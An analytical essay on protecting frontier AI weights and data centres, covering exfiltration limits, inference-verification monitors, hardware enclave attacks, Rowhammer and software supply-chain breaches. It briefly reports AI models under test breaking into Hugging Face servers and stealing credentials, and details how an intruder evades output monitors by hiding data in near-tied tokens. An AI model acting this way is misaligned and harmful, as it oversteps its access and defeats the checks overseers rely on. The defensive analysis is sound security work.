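The scores also date from 2024, and RAND warned that AI-specific attacks, deception of staff and password cracking could all change very quickly. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The test suggests that the score of 2 for lone professionals is now too low, at least on finding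 new flaws. It is weak evidence about amateurs, because the researchers were professionals.

### Limits on outgoing data

Most of these routes end with the attacker sending about a terabyte of data out over a network. Developers can slow that transfer however the attacker got in. Slowing it doesn't stop a thief who carries off a drive or a customer who distils the model from its answers.

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by putting every machine that holds them behind a gateway that limits the rate of outgoing data. The limit is set in hardware, as SL4 calls for, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. Legitimate results still get through, but copying out the weights would take long enough for the security team to cut the connection.

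The time needed to steal a file over a network is its size divided by the transfer rate. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so transferring it at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

The limit has to apply to all the machines together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of one megabit per second, together they could send out ten gigabits per second, and the attacker would have the full terabyte in just over 13 minutes.

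RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not hinder legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems. A storage server or research cluster has little reason to send large amounts of data outside, so its owner can set a low limit without hindering much legitimate work.

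A public service is a much harder case because its purpose is to send data out. Suppose a busy one sends its users four megabytes of text a second, which adds up to a terabyte about every 2.9 days. The owner can't set the limit below that rate without turning customers away. An intruder who controlled the servers and could replace all the answers with pieces of the weights would therefore be able to send out a terabyte of weights in the same time without exceeding the limit.

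A careful intruder would hide the data in normal-looking answers, a technique known as steganography, because users would notice strings of digits and a simple filter would catch them. For example, the server could write "big" to send a zero and "large" to send a one.

### Checking that the answers came from the model

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to detect this. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server then draws one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token. An intruder who wants to hide data has to depart from the prescribed tokens somewhere. The check works as follows:

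1. The server that faces customers logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model, picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. For each position in an answer, the verification server works out which token the seed should have produced and compares it with the token the customer received.
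4. If the differences exceed a set threshold, the security team investigates.

Checking an answer takes less hardware time than writing it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process all the positions in one pass instead of one after another. This uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently. The verifier also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If a service sends a terabyte of text a day in answers averaging two kilobytes, and an intruder has tampered with 1 per cent of them, checking one answer in 5,000 would turn up about a thousand bad ones a day.

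Verification is difficult because even an uncompromised server doesn't always reproduce its own answers. Computers round off numbers, and accelerators may add them in a different order from one run to the next, so the token probabilities differ very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2 per cent of positions. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that small numerical errors could plausibly have produced, and an intruder can hide data in the choice among those tokens.

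The number of acceptable tokens limits how much the intruder can hide. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A free choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens carries 17 bits, a choice between two carries one bit, and a position with only one acceptable token carries nothing. In a rough model where 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, about a thousandth of what a free choice carries.

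Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the verifier left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity, with a false-positive rate of under 1 per cent, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At four megabytes a second, stealing the same model would take about 19 months instead of 2.9 days.

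These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the intruder can't reach the verification server or the logs, that the intruder can't predict which answers will be checked, and that no side channel exists. Rinberg and colleagues also said that the method only detects hidden messages and can't protect weights on its own.

Rinberg and colleagues divided tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but left each operator to decide how much suspicion should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) later tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule raised false alarms on nearly every stream of honest answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only highly ranked tokens, which the rule classed as suspicious at worst.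 The original limit on leakage is still valid, but only if someone acts when suspicious tokens become more common than usual.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the rule with a running total of evidence. Their monitor first uses honest traffic to estimate how often an answer contains a mismatch that a near-tie would not easily explain. It then multiplies the total upward whenever such mismatches occur more often than expected, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 200. This method guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, provided that traffic stays similar to the honest sample.

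In tests on four open-weight models, two of which Rinberg and colleagues had also used, the new monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed did better by hiding data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The monitor caught this attack on one 32-billion-parameter model when it leaked 0.026 bits per token, but on a model of similar size with a different design it missed a faster leak of 0.030 bits per token throughout the 250-answer test.

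Such a leak is slow. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the busy service in the earlier example sends a million tokens a second, so stealing a terabyte at 0.030 bits per token would take more than eight years. An algorithmic insight that fits into 500 bytes would be out in a fraction of a second. Verification is therefore useful for weights precisely because they are so large, and does almost nothing for passwords or ideas. (Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, so at least one frontier developer has taken an interest in the method.)

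### How compression weakens these defences

All these times assume that a terabyte really has to leave. Engineers normally compress a model so that it runs faster or on cheaper chips, which means the compressed version has to work straight away. A thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that models shrink 10 to 100 times further than standard practice suggests if the thief is willing to pay for that repair. (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimated that thefts which would once have taken months might then take days.)

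The table applies those factors to a one-terabyte model. The last row assumes that verification slows the theft exactly 200-fold.

| Way out | 1 terabyte | Compressed 10-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection of 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Limit of 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| Public service sending 4 megabytes of text per second | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
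| The same service with verified answers | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |

At the upper end, compression cancels nearly all of the gain from verification. If verification slows the leak 200-fold but compression makes the file 100 times smaller, the theft takes only twice as long as it would with neither. The length of the delay matters because a model that takes 19 months to leak will probably be out of date before the thief has all of it, while one that leaks in six days will not.

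The 100-fold figure is probably too pessimistic for some models. A developer that already stores its weights in four bits, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3, has already made part of the possible reduction. The thief also has to compress the weights inside the developer's network before sending them out, and that unusual activity might attract attention. Even 10-fold compression, however, would cut the time that a limit of one megabit per second gives the security team from three months to nine days. Developers should set limits on the assumption that the file will shrink, and count on the security team noticing within days.

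### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report, a review that independent experts write for governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. These leaks don't contradict the report's finding, because nobody broke into either company. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. The leaks support the advice to keep few copies, but they provide little evidence of how well a developer's own servers would withstand an attack.

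The breaches that became public in 2026 also did not reach model weights. The Discord group used Claude Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code in a test.

One reply is that developers and governments keep such incidents quiet, so the public record means little. OpenAI's 2023 breach is the best evidence for this. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. If nobody had talked to a reporter, a leading developer might have kept a serious intrusion from the public indefinitely.

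But the same breach is weak evidence that anyone has stolen weights. According to The New York Times, the intruder read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The leaked information was closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, so the case is at least as good an argument for protecting insights first.

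RAND's interviews further support the reply. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most state-backed intruders go undiscovered for years. Suppose one weight theft in four became public. The chance that every theft stayed secret would be 56 per cent if there had been two, and about 10 per cent if there had been eight. The lack of public cases is therefore consistent with one or two thefts but hard to reconcile with dozens, unless far fewer than one in four become public.

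Strong defences do not explain the clean record. According to security assessments described in *חשש בארה"ב*, a December 2026 article on the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI and Anthropic were not well enough protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks. The article also warned that better security could cost the companies a great deal.

The record is probably better evidence about criminals than about states. A gang that stole a frontier model would want to sell it, rent it out or demand a ransom, and each of those would tend to expose the theft. An intelligence service could secretly run the model on its own machines for years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that would let a developer prove where a copy came from. These would help against the gang, but not against an intelligence service that never lets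 the developer examine its copy.

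## The case for putting chips, data centres and their suppliers first

The defences around model weights work only if the machines running those defences are sound. A gateway that limits outgoing data depends on its own circuits, and a server that checks answers for hidden messages depends on its processor actually running the checking program. People who would protect hardware first cite this dependence, and add that tampering is hard to find once a machine is installed and that a damaged data centre can take months to restore.

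Encryption doesn't remove the dependence, because a chip has to read the weights to use them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers were still too slow for large models in mid-2025, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic. Nvidia's accelerators offer a confidential mode that restricts who may read their memory, but Jain and colleagues point out that the weights in that memory remain unencrypted. An attacker who gains control of the memory therefore gets the weights, even if the software is secure.

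### Routes that run beneath the software

An attacker can sometimes work out a secret, usually an encryption key, by closely measuring a side channel, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these measurements. Independent researchers can't easily check this because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

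Side channels tend to leak data so slowly that they are nearly useless for stealing weights directly. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years. But a typical encryption key is only 256 bits long and would leak at the same rate in just over four minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, reasoning that nobody can use them without the key. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only the key, so the size of the weights would no longer help the defender.

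The published evidence is less alarming than that arithmetic. RAND's experts gave a crime syndicate at most a one-in-five chance of succeeding with a side channel, and a top state roughly even odds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) timed transfers between a processor and an Nvidia H100 accelerator in confidential mode and found that large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones. The timing could reveal how much data had moved, but not its contents.

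An attacker inside the building may not need such subtle clues. Jain and colleagues cite the Hermes experiment, in which an observer on the link between processor and accelerator rebuilt a neural network exactly from the traffic. Serving software makes this easier because it stores weights in long unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the blocks to make a raw copy of the memory hard to reassemble. They present this as a way to increase the effort theft takes, and it does not work against someone who controls the server's operating system.

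Attackers can also tamper with equipment in the factory or on its way to the site. IAPS includes cables, cooling and power systems in this risk as well as computing hardware, since any of them could carry a backdoor. Backdoors are difficult to find. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern accelerator to probe its insides will probably ruin it. They count this as an obstacle to thieves, but it must also hinder inspectors.

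Examining a chip from the outside doesn't establish that it can be trusted either. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small stores through which other hardware reads and changes its settings. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what they do. They are probably harmless leftovers from ordinary management, though a customer has to take Nvidia's word for it. Public evidence of implants in AI data centres is thin, which could mean that implants are rare or that nobody can find them.

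Attackers can get in through firmware without visiting the factory. Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart the machine, update it or check its temperature remotely. The controller runs beneath the operating system, so an intruder there can survive a complete reinstallation of the software above. Nvidia's security researchers warn that a compromised controller gives attackers lasting access to every system it manages, and that this access is often difficult or impossible to detect.

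These controllers usually have their own network, and IAPS lists management networks among the ways a thief could take weights out. A developer that limits its main network to one megabit per second gains little if the management network can carry a gigabit per second. Guo and Tomlinson therefore seem right to rank firmware tampering highly.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to these problems. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it handles. A developer could rent a server from Amazon and rely on Intel and Nvidia to keep Amazon from reading its model's weights. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment.

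For this to work, the developer needs proof that a distant machine is genuine before sending it anything secret. Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of the process for Nvidia's H100, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic described how to use such proof to release weights. Together the steps are as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can use this root key, and Nvidia signs a certificate that vouches for it.
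2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the next piece of firmware for Nvidia's signature before running it. That piece checks the next one, and so on up the chain.
3. The chip also measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It mixes some of these measurements with its built-in secret to produce a second key, which it uses only for signing reports.
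4. The customer's software asks the chip for its certificates. It checks that they lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The chip sends a signed report with 64 measurement records. The customer's software compares them with a list of approved values from Nvidia and rejects the chip if any differ.
6. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, produces a similar report about the virtual machine that will use the accelerator (a virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, which the customer rents).
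7. The enclave sends its signed proof to a key service, along with a one-time public key. If the proof is in order, the service locks the decryption key for the weights with that public key, so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave then decrypts the weights.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential mode on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypts the links between accelerators. Large models need this because they don't fit on one accelerator. The H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one 80-gigabyte accelerator at a time, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them.

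The testers also found small leaks, because the H100 system encrypted the contents of commands between processor and accelerator but left much of their metadata readable. A hostile host could track the commands and perhaps make the system repeat, skip or reorder some. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia. They could not assess the path that ordinary AI programs use most, because Nvidia does not publish the code for it.

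The last step has a larger weakness. It is most convenient for a developer to run the key service in its own cloud account, but an intruder who took over an administrator's login there could change the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a chip. Running the key service inside an enclave avoids this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring it. They also say it is hard to engineer, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

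Hardware and software therefore depend on each other for security, and hardware security also depends on accounts. Attestation confirms that an approved program is running, but it does not detect flaws in that program. An attacker needs only one layer to fail, so the other layers' dependence on hardware is not enough reason to put hardware first.

### When an attacker can touch the machine

Confidential computing is designed to protect against attackers with extensive control over a server's software, but against only a limited range of physical attacks. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia, an attacker may control the host's operating system, replace firmware, unplug the accelerator and monitor traffic on its cables. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its memory. It also excludes attacks on availability,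 because whoever runs the server can always switch it off.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that a physical attack can be much cheaper than people had thought. They built equipment for eavesdropping on a server's memory from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their research became public in October 2025.

The researchers' device sat between the memory and the processor and recorded encrypted data as it passed. Server processors encrypt the same data into the same scrambled text each time, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually match them to known contents. The researchers used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, from a machine that had passed checks as fully trusted and up to date. They also attacked AMD's newest protections.

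With the Intel key, they could sign false reports for unprotected machines. They also passed off an Nvidia report from one computer as another's, and ran AI workloads outside any enclave and still passed the checks. A key service that accepted such a report would release the key to the weights. The attacker might not need to enter the developer's data centre, because a key from any genuine server of the right kind could make the false report look valid.

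AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because the product does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on current processors through an update. Intel had earlier responded to two similar attacks on older machines by advising customers to find out how the machines they trust are physically protected.

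That advice is reasonable for a frontier developer, which knows where its servers are. It can keep a list of processors in guarded buildings and send keys only to those. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and some blockchain services, which let strangers supply the machines, are already adopting them. An attacker then has to reach a particular server in a guarded building. But the developer has to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

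For SL4 and SL5, the top two levels of its scale, RAND wants enclaves that protect against physical attacks, but two of the main processor makers say theirs do not cover such attacks. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth by importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so the field appears to want both better use of existing enclaves and something stronger. RAND's purpose-built secure data centres would also restrict physical access.

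Guards are not always enough, because some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then read out the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could make an unsafe machine look properly updated. A company can replace old processors, but only if it knows they need replacing.

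### Changing bits in an accelerator's memory

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips. Each bit is stored as a tiny electric charge in a row of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can use this to alter data they don't have permission to change. Researchers had known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer*, published in July 2025, reported the first such attack on the memory of a graphics processor.

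The target was an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. The researchers cut a model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to about 1 per cent by flipping a single bit, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. One bit can do so much damage because some bits set the scale of a number. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the right one makes a small weight 65,536 times larger.

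Nvidia responded by urging customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025), which stores extra bits so the card can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent, so some owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* (2026) then showed that flipped bits could give an attacker control of the card's memory and potentially the whole computer, but still only with error correction off.

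Lin, Qu and colleagues got past error correction in August 2026 (*GPUThor*). Their attack produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on four workstation cards, enough that two or three sometimes landed in the same block. The A6000 was the only card they could test with error correction on, and they caused about one unrepairable error an hour on it, each of which crashed the card. If a cloud company needs 18 minutes to bring a machine back, an attacker could keep the card out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. They also took full control of the host computer.

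OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) passed on Nvidia's updated guidance to research computing centres. The update adds a second defence that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach. Nvidia says this can block or greatly limit the takeover. It stopped one version of the attack, but Lin and colleagues got around it by using a rarer triple error that the card silently corrected to the wrong value. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

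None of this amounts to an attack on a frontier model. Most accelerators that serve the largest models use high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues produced no bit flips on the cards they tested with that memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) also notes that confidential mode gives a whole accelerator to one customer, which keeps an attacker's data away from the victim's. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, called such attacks complex and largely theoretical, which was fair for attacks on frontier weights.

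The sequence is more worrying as a sign of how quickly hardware advice goes out of date. Nvidia's recommended defence held for 13 months, while companies normally keep their accelerators for years. I don't expect high-bandwidth memory to stay safe just because nobody has broken it yet.

### Parts made in China

Attackers can interfere with the equipment around a chip instead of breaking the chip itself. IAPS warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which Chinese agencies could tamper with or withhold. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names several of the suppliers. The table lists what each kind of part might allow an attacker to do.

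| Part | Chinese suppliers named | If someone doctors it | If supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed circuit boards | Victory Giant Tech | An attacker gains a place next to the chips to tap or alter signals | New servers arrive late |
| Optical transceivers, which send data between machines as light | Innolight | Traffic leaks or fails, though encryption limits what a spy can read | Operators can't connect new racks or replace failed links |
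| Liquid cooling | Lingyi iTech, Feilong Auto Components | Machines overheat or shut down | A site with failed cooling stays idle |
| Generators and transformers | None | Power fails at a moment the attacker chooses | A damaged site stays without power |

The American Security Project names these companies as suppliers but does not accuse them of tampering. An exporter caught planting a backdoor would probably lose its Western customers, so a Chinese agency has reason to save that option for a crisis. Delaying deliveries would be much easier to deny. Delays don't help a spy, however, so the cooling and power equipment matters far more for outages than for theft.

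IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. That would reduce China's ability to withhold parts, but tampering would remain a risk because, as IAPS accepts, products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Moving production also takes time, and operators are ordering equipment now.

### The $20,000 attack

The best-known claim about sabotage comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In April 2025 its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, published a report on the weaknesses of American AI data centres. According to TIME, which saw a redacted version, they described an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

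The Harrises spent a year on the research. They visited a leading American technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage, and interviewed national security officials, data centre operators and former AI company staff. They heard of one AI data centre where attackers had stolen intellectual property, and of another where a failed attack on one component would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded.

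The report does not name the companies or the component, and the public version does not explain how the $20,000 attack would work. Withholding these details is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't check the price or tell whether it includes the cost of finding the weak point and getting near it. A former OpenAI researcher also told the Harrises about two flaws that could expose model weights, one of which the company had allegedly left open for months. OpenAI replied that the claims were unclear and appeared outdated.

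The two dollar figures also overstate how lopsided the attack is, because the site would not lose its whole value. If the owner expects to use $2 billion of buildings and equipment for five years, six months to a year offline would waste $200 million to $400 million, plus any lost business. That is still at least 10,000 times the supposed price of the attack.

If the cost estimate is correct, far more people than just foreign spies could afford the attack. It would cost twice the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional and one-fiftieth of the budget it assumes for a crime syndicate. With so many potential attackers, it would be surprising that the Harrises could point only to a failed attempt. Perhaps few criminals see a way to profit from a broken data centre, or perhaps the attack needs inside knowledge that is hard to buy.

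The length of the outage is easier to believe than the price. The Harrises found that many critical parts come mostly or only from China, and that some have waiting lists of several years. An operator that loses a large transformer and has no spare must wait for a replacement, whatever caused the failure. They also predicted that deliveries from China would slow "mysteriously" as Beijing kept parts for itself. This prediction will be hard to test because a worldwide building boom would lengthen the waiting lists anyway.

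### Attacks on working data centres

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 provide firmer evidence about recovery times. Within days, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because the damage was physical (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The outages affected banks and payment services, among others (Kahn, Fortune, 2026).

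The problems continued for weeks. Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), and Tom's Hardware dated the last reported strike to early April. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), so even one of the world's richest companies could not repair physical damage quickly.

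Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can fail without stopping the others. The first strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. If each zone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each month, exactly two would fail together in about three months out of 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy aims at several zones, because the failures are no longer independent. Customers who wanted protection needed a copy of their service in another region, and Amazon encouraged those affected to move.

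These were wartime attacks on general cloud services close to Iran, so they are weak evidence of how likely a strike on a training cluster in Texas is. They are more relevant to sites abroad. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups in the United States have used homemade explosives against generators and other equipment outside data centres. Attackers can also target a data centre's electricity or water supply without going near the site. The Chinese state-linked hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both. American officials believe the group wanted the ability to disrupt such services during a conflict over Taiwan. A data centre with its own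 generators can keep running through a short power cut, but it may still need water for cooling.

Extreme weather can also take a data centre offline. The American Security Project cites the analytics firm First Street, which found that 79 per cent of the 97 data centre markets it tracks face acute risk from hazards such as flooding, extreme wind and wildfire. This risk is a reason to spend on spare capacity in other places, which helps whatever causes an outage, though it doesn't strengthen the case for worrying about sabotage.

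### Rare attacks and slow repairs

Sceptics can fairly object that attackers rarely need such difficult methods. RAND's scores give even an amateur a roughly 50% chance of getting closer to the weights by deceiving staff or using exposed credentials, but at most a 20% chance by using side channels or defeating hardware protection. The known breaches fit this pattern. The group that reached Claude Mythos used a contractor's credentials, and no public case involves a side channel or a doctored chip. A developer with weak passwords would do better to fix them before spending money on shielding.

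The objection's point about cost is weaker than it was. *TEE.fail* cut the cost of one kind of physical attack about 170-fold, to within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur. Skill and access still limit who can carry out the attack, but defenders can no longer assume that the cost of equipment will keep hobbyists out.

People who favour securing hardware first reply that rare attacks deserve attention when their effects last. Staff can reset a password in minutes and usually patch software in days, but they can't patch the memory encryption in an Intel processor, and a replacement transformer may have to be built before they can install it.

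The strength of this reply depends on how rare the attacks are. Suppose a stolen password leads to a two-day outage and sabotage to a six-month one. Sabotage causes more lost time overall unless password attacks are at least 90 times as common. If the sabotaged site provides only a tenth of the company's capacity, while the password attack stops the whole service, the threshold falls to nine times. Nobody has good figures for either frequency, but the comparison suggests that a company with one giant training site should worry about sabotage much more than a company with many interchangeable ones.

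Slow repair makes theft more likely because it gives thieves more chances to exploit a flaw. If attackers had a 2 per cent chance of success each month, their chance of getting in would be about 50 per cent if the flaw took three years to fix, compared with 2 per cent if it took one month. Once a model is stolen, the loss is permanent whether the thief used a password or a flaw in a chip.

Hardware protections are hard to add later, so a developer should settle hardware questions before placing a large order, including whether the enclaves work across many accelerators and which spare parts to keep on site. At a data centre that is already running, securing accounts and software will usually provide more protection for the money, with spare transformers and cooling parts the most likely exception.

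## The case for putting software and deployment pipelines first

The case for protecting software and deployment pipelines first is based on how attackers usually get in. Most use a stolen password or key, a poisoned software package, a contractor's account or a carelessly configured service.

The systems that serve models to users are the hardest part to close off. A developer can keep a training cluster off the internet, but a public service has to accept requests from strangers and run in many places, often on other companies' machines. It also runs largely on other people's code. In the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, Brackett (2026) notes that nearly every AI system, including the commercial frontier models, depends on open-source packages.

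Many organisations don't know exactly what they depend on. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study based on a workshop with government and industry, found that 78 per cent of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. That is about 14 people, as only 18 answered the survey.

The public record of 2026 supports the argument about credentials and packages fairly well. It is less useful for comparing attacks on them with attacks on hardware, which are harder to detect.

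### From a data supplier back to a security scanner

The pipeline begins with training data, and developers buy much of their specialised data from outside firms. A supplier's files can reveal both what a developer trains its models on and how it trains them. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to produce data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

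According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the intruders may have obtained training methods, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and more than 40,000 people are involved in a class action. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data, but the company was still reviewing its own datasets. These reports describe theft, not tampering, but an intruder who can read a supplier's files can sometimes change them too, and a few altered training examples would be much harder for a developer to notice than a leak.

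Code can leak without an attacker. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records a separate exposure of Anthropic source code that did not involve a hack.

The intruders got into Mercor through the next stage, an open-source package. LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application switch between models from different companies, so it often has access to the keys for several AI services. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, on 24 March 2026. A researcher at FutureSearch raised the alarm after the code severely disrupted his computer, so a less disruptive program might have gone undetected for longer.

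The poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco (Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026)). A company's presence in the archive does not prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

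The attack did not affect anyone who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. That image's components were "pinned", meaning that it used fixed versions instead of fetching the newest ones. The attackers did not change LiteLLM's public source code.

A weakness in the build system, which turns source code into a finished release, let the attackers publish false versions without changing the source. A build system needs credentials to publish software, and it runs many outside tools that may be able to read them. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack started with one of these tools, Trivy, which they used to scan their code for security flaws.

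Trivy's maker, Aqua, disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March. It then replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once, and it thinks the attacker may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. The attacker compromised Trivy again on 19 March, and poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared five days later.

An incomplete clean-up at a security company therefore probably led, within about a month, to a breach at a supplier to three frontier developers, none of which could have fixed the original mistake.

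### Model stores, servers and shared machines

A model store holds models for people or machines to download. If an intruder replaces a popular model, everyone who downloads it afterwards gets the false version. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a well-known public store. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios mentions no changes to the hosted models.

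Inference servers have to hold secrets and keep working under a constant stream of outside requests. Some of the best public evidence about this stage concerns LiteLLM's gateway, which customers run between their applications and the inference servers. LiteLLM (2026) reported in March that a logging flaw could copy customers' access keys, unencrypted, into records that administrators and monitoring staff could read. The flaw did not interrupt calls to the models, and LiteLLM did not report that anyone had exploited it.

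The same gateway also had an outage in September 2026, when a one-line code change made its record of failed requests roughly double in size with every retry. At one large customer, this exhausted the machines' memory, and thousands of requests failed. No attacker caused this outage, but someone who could slip one line into a gateway could cause a similar one deliberately.

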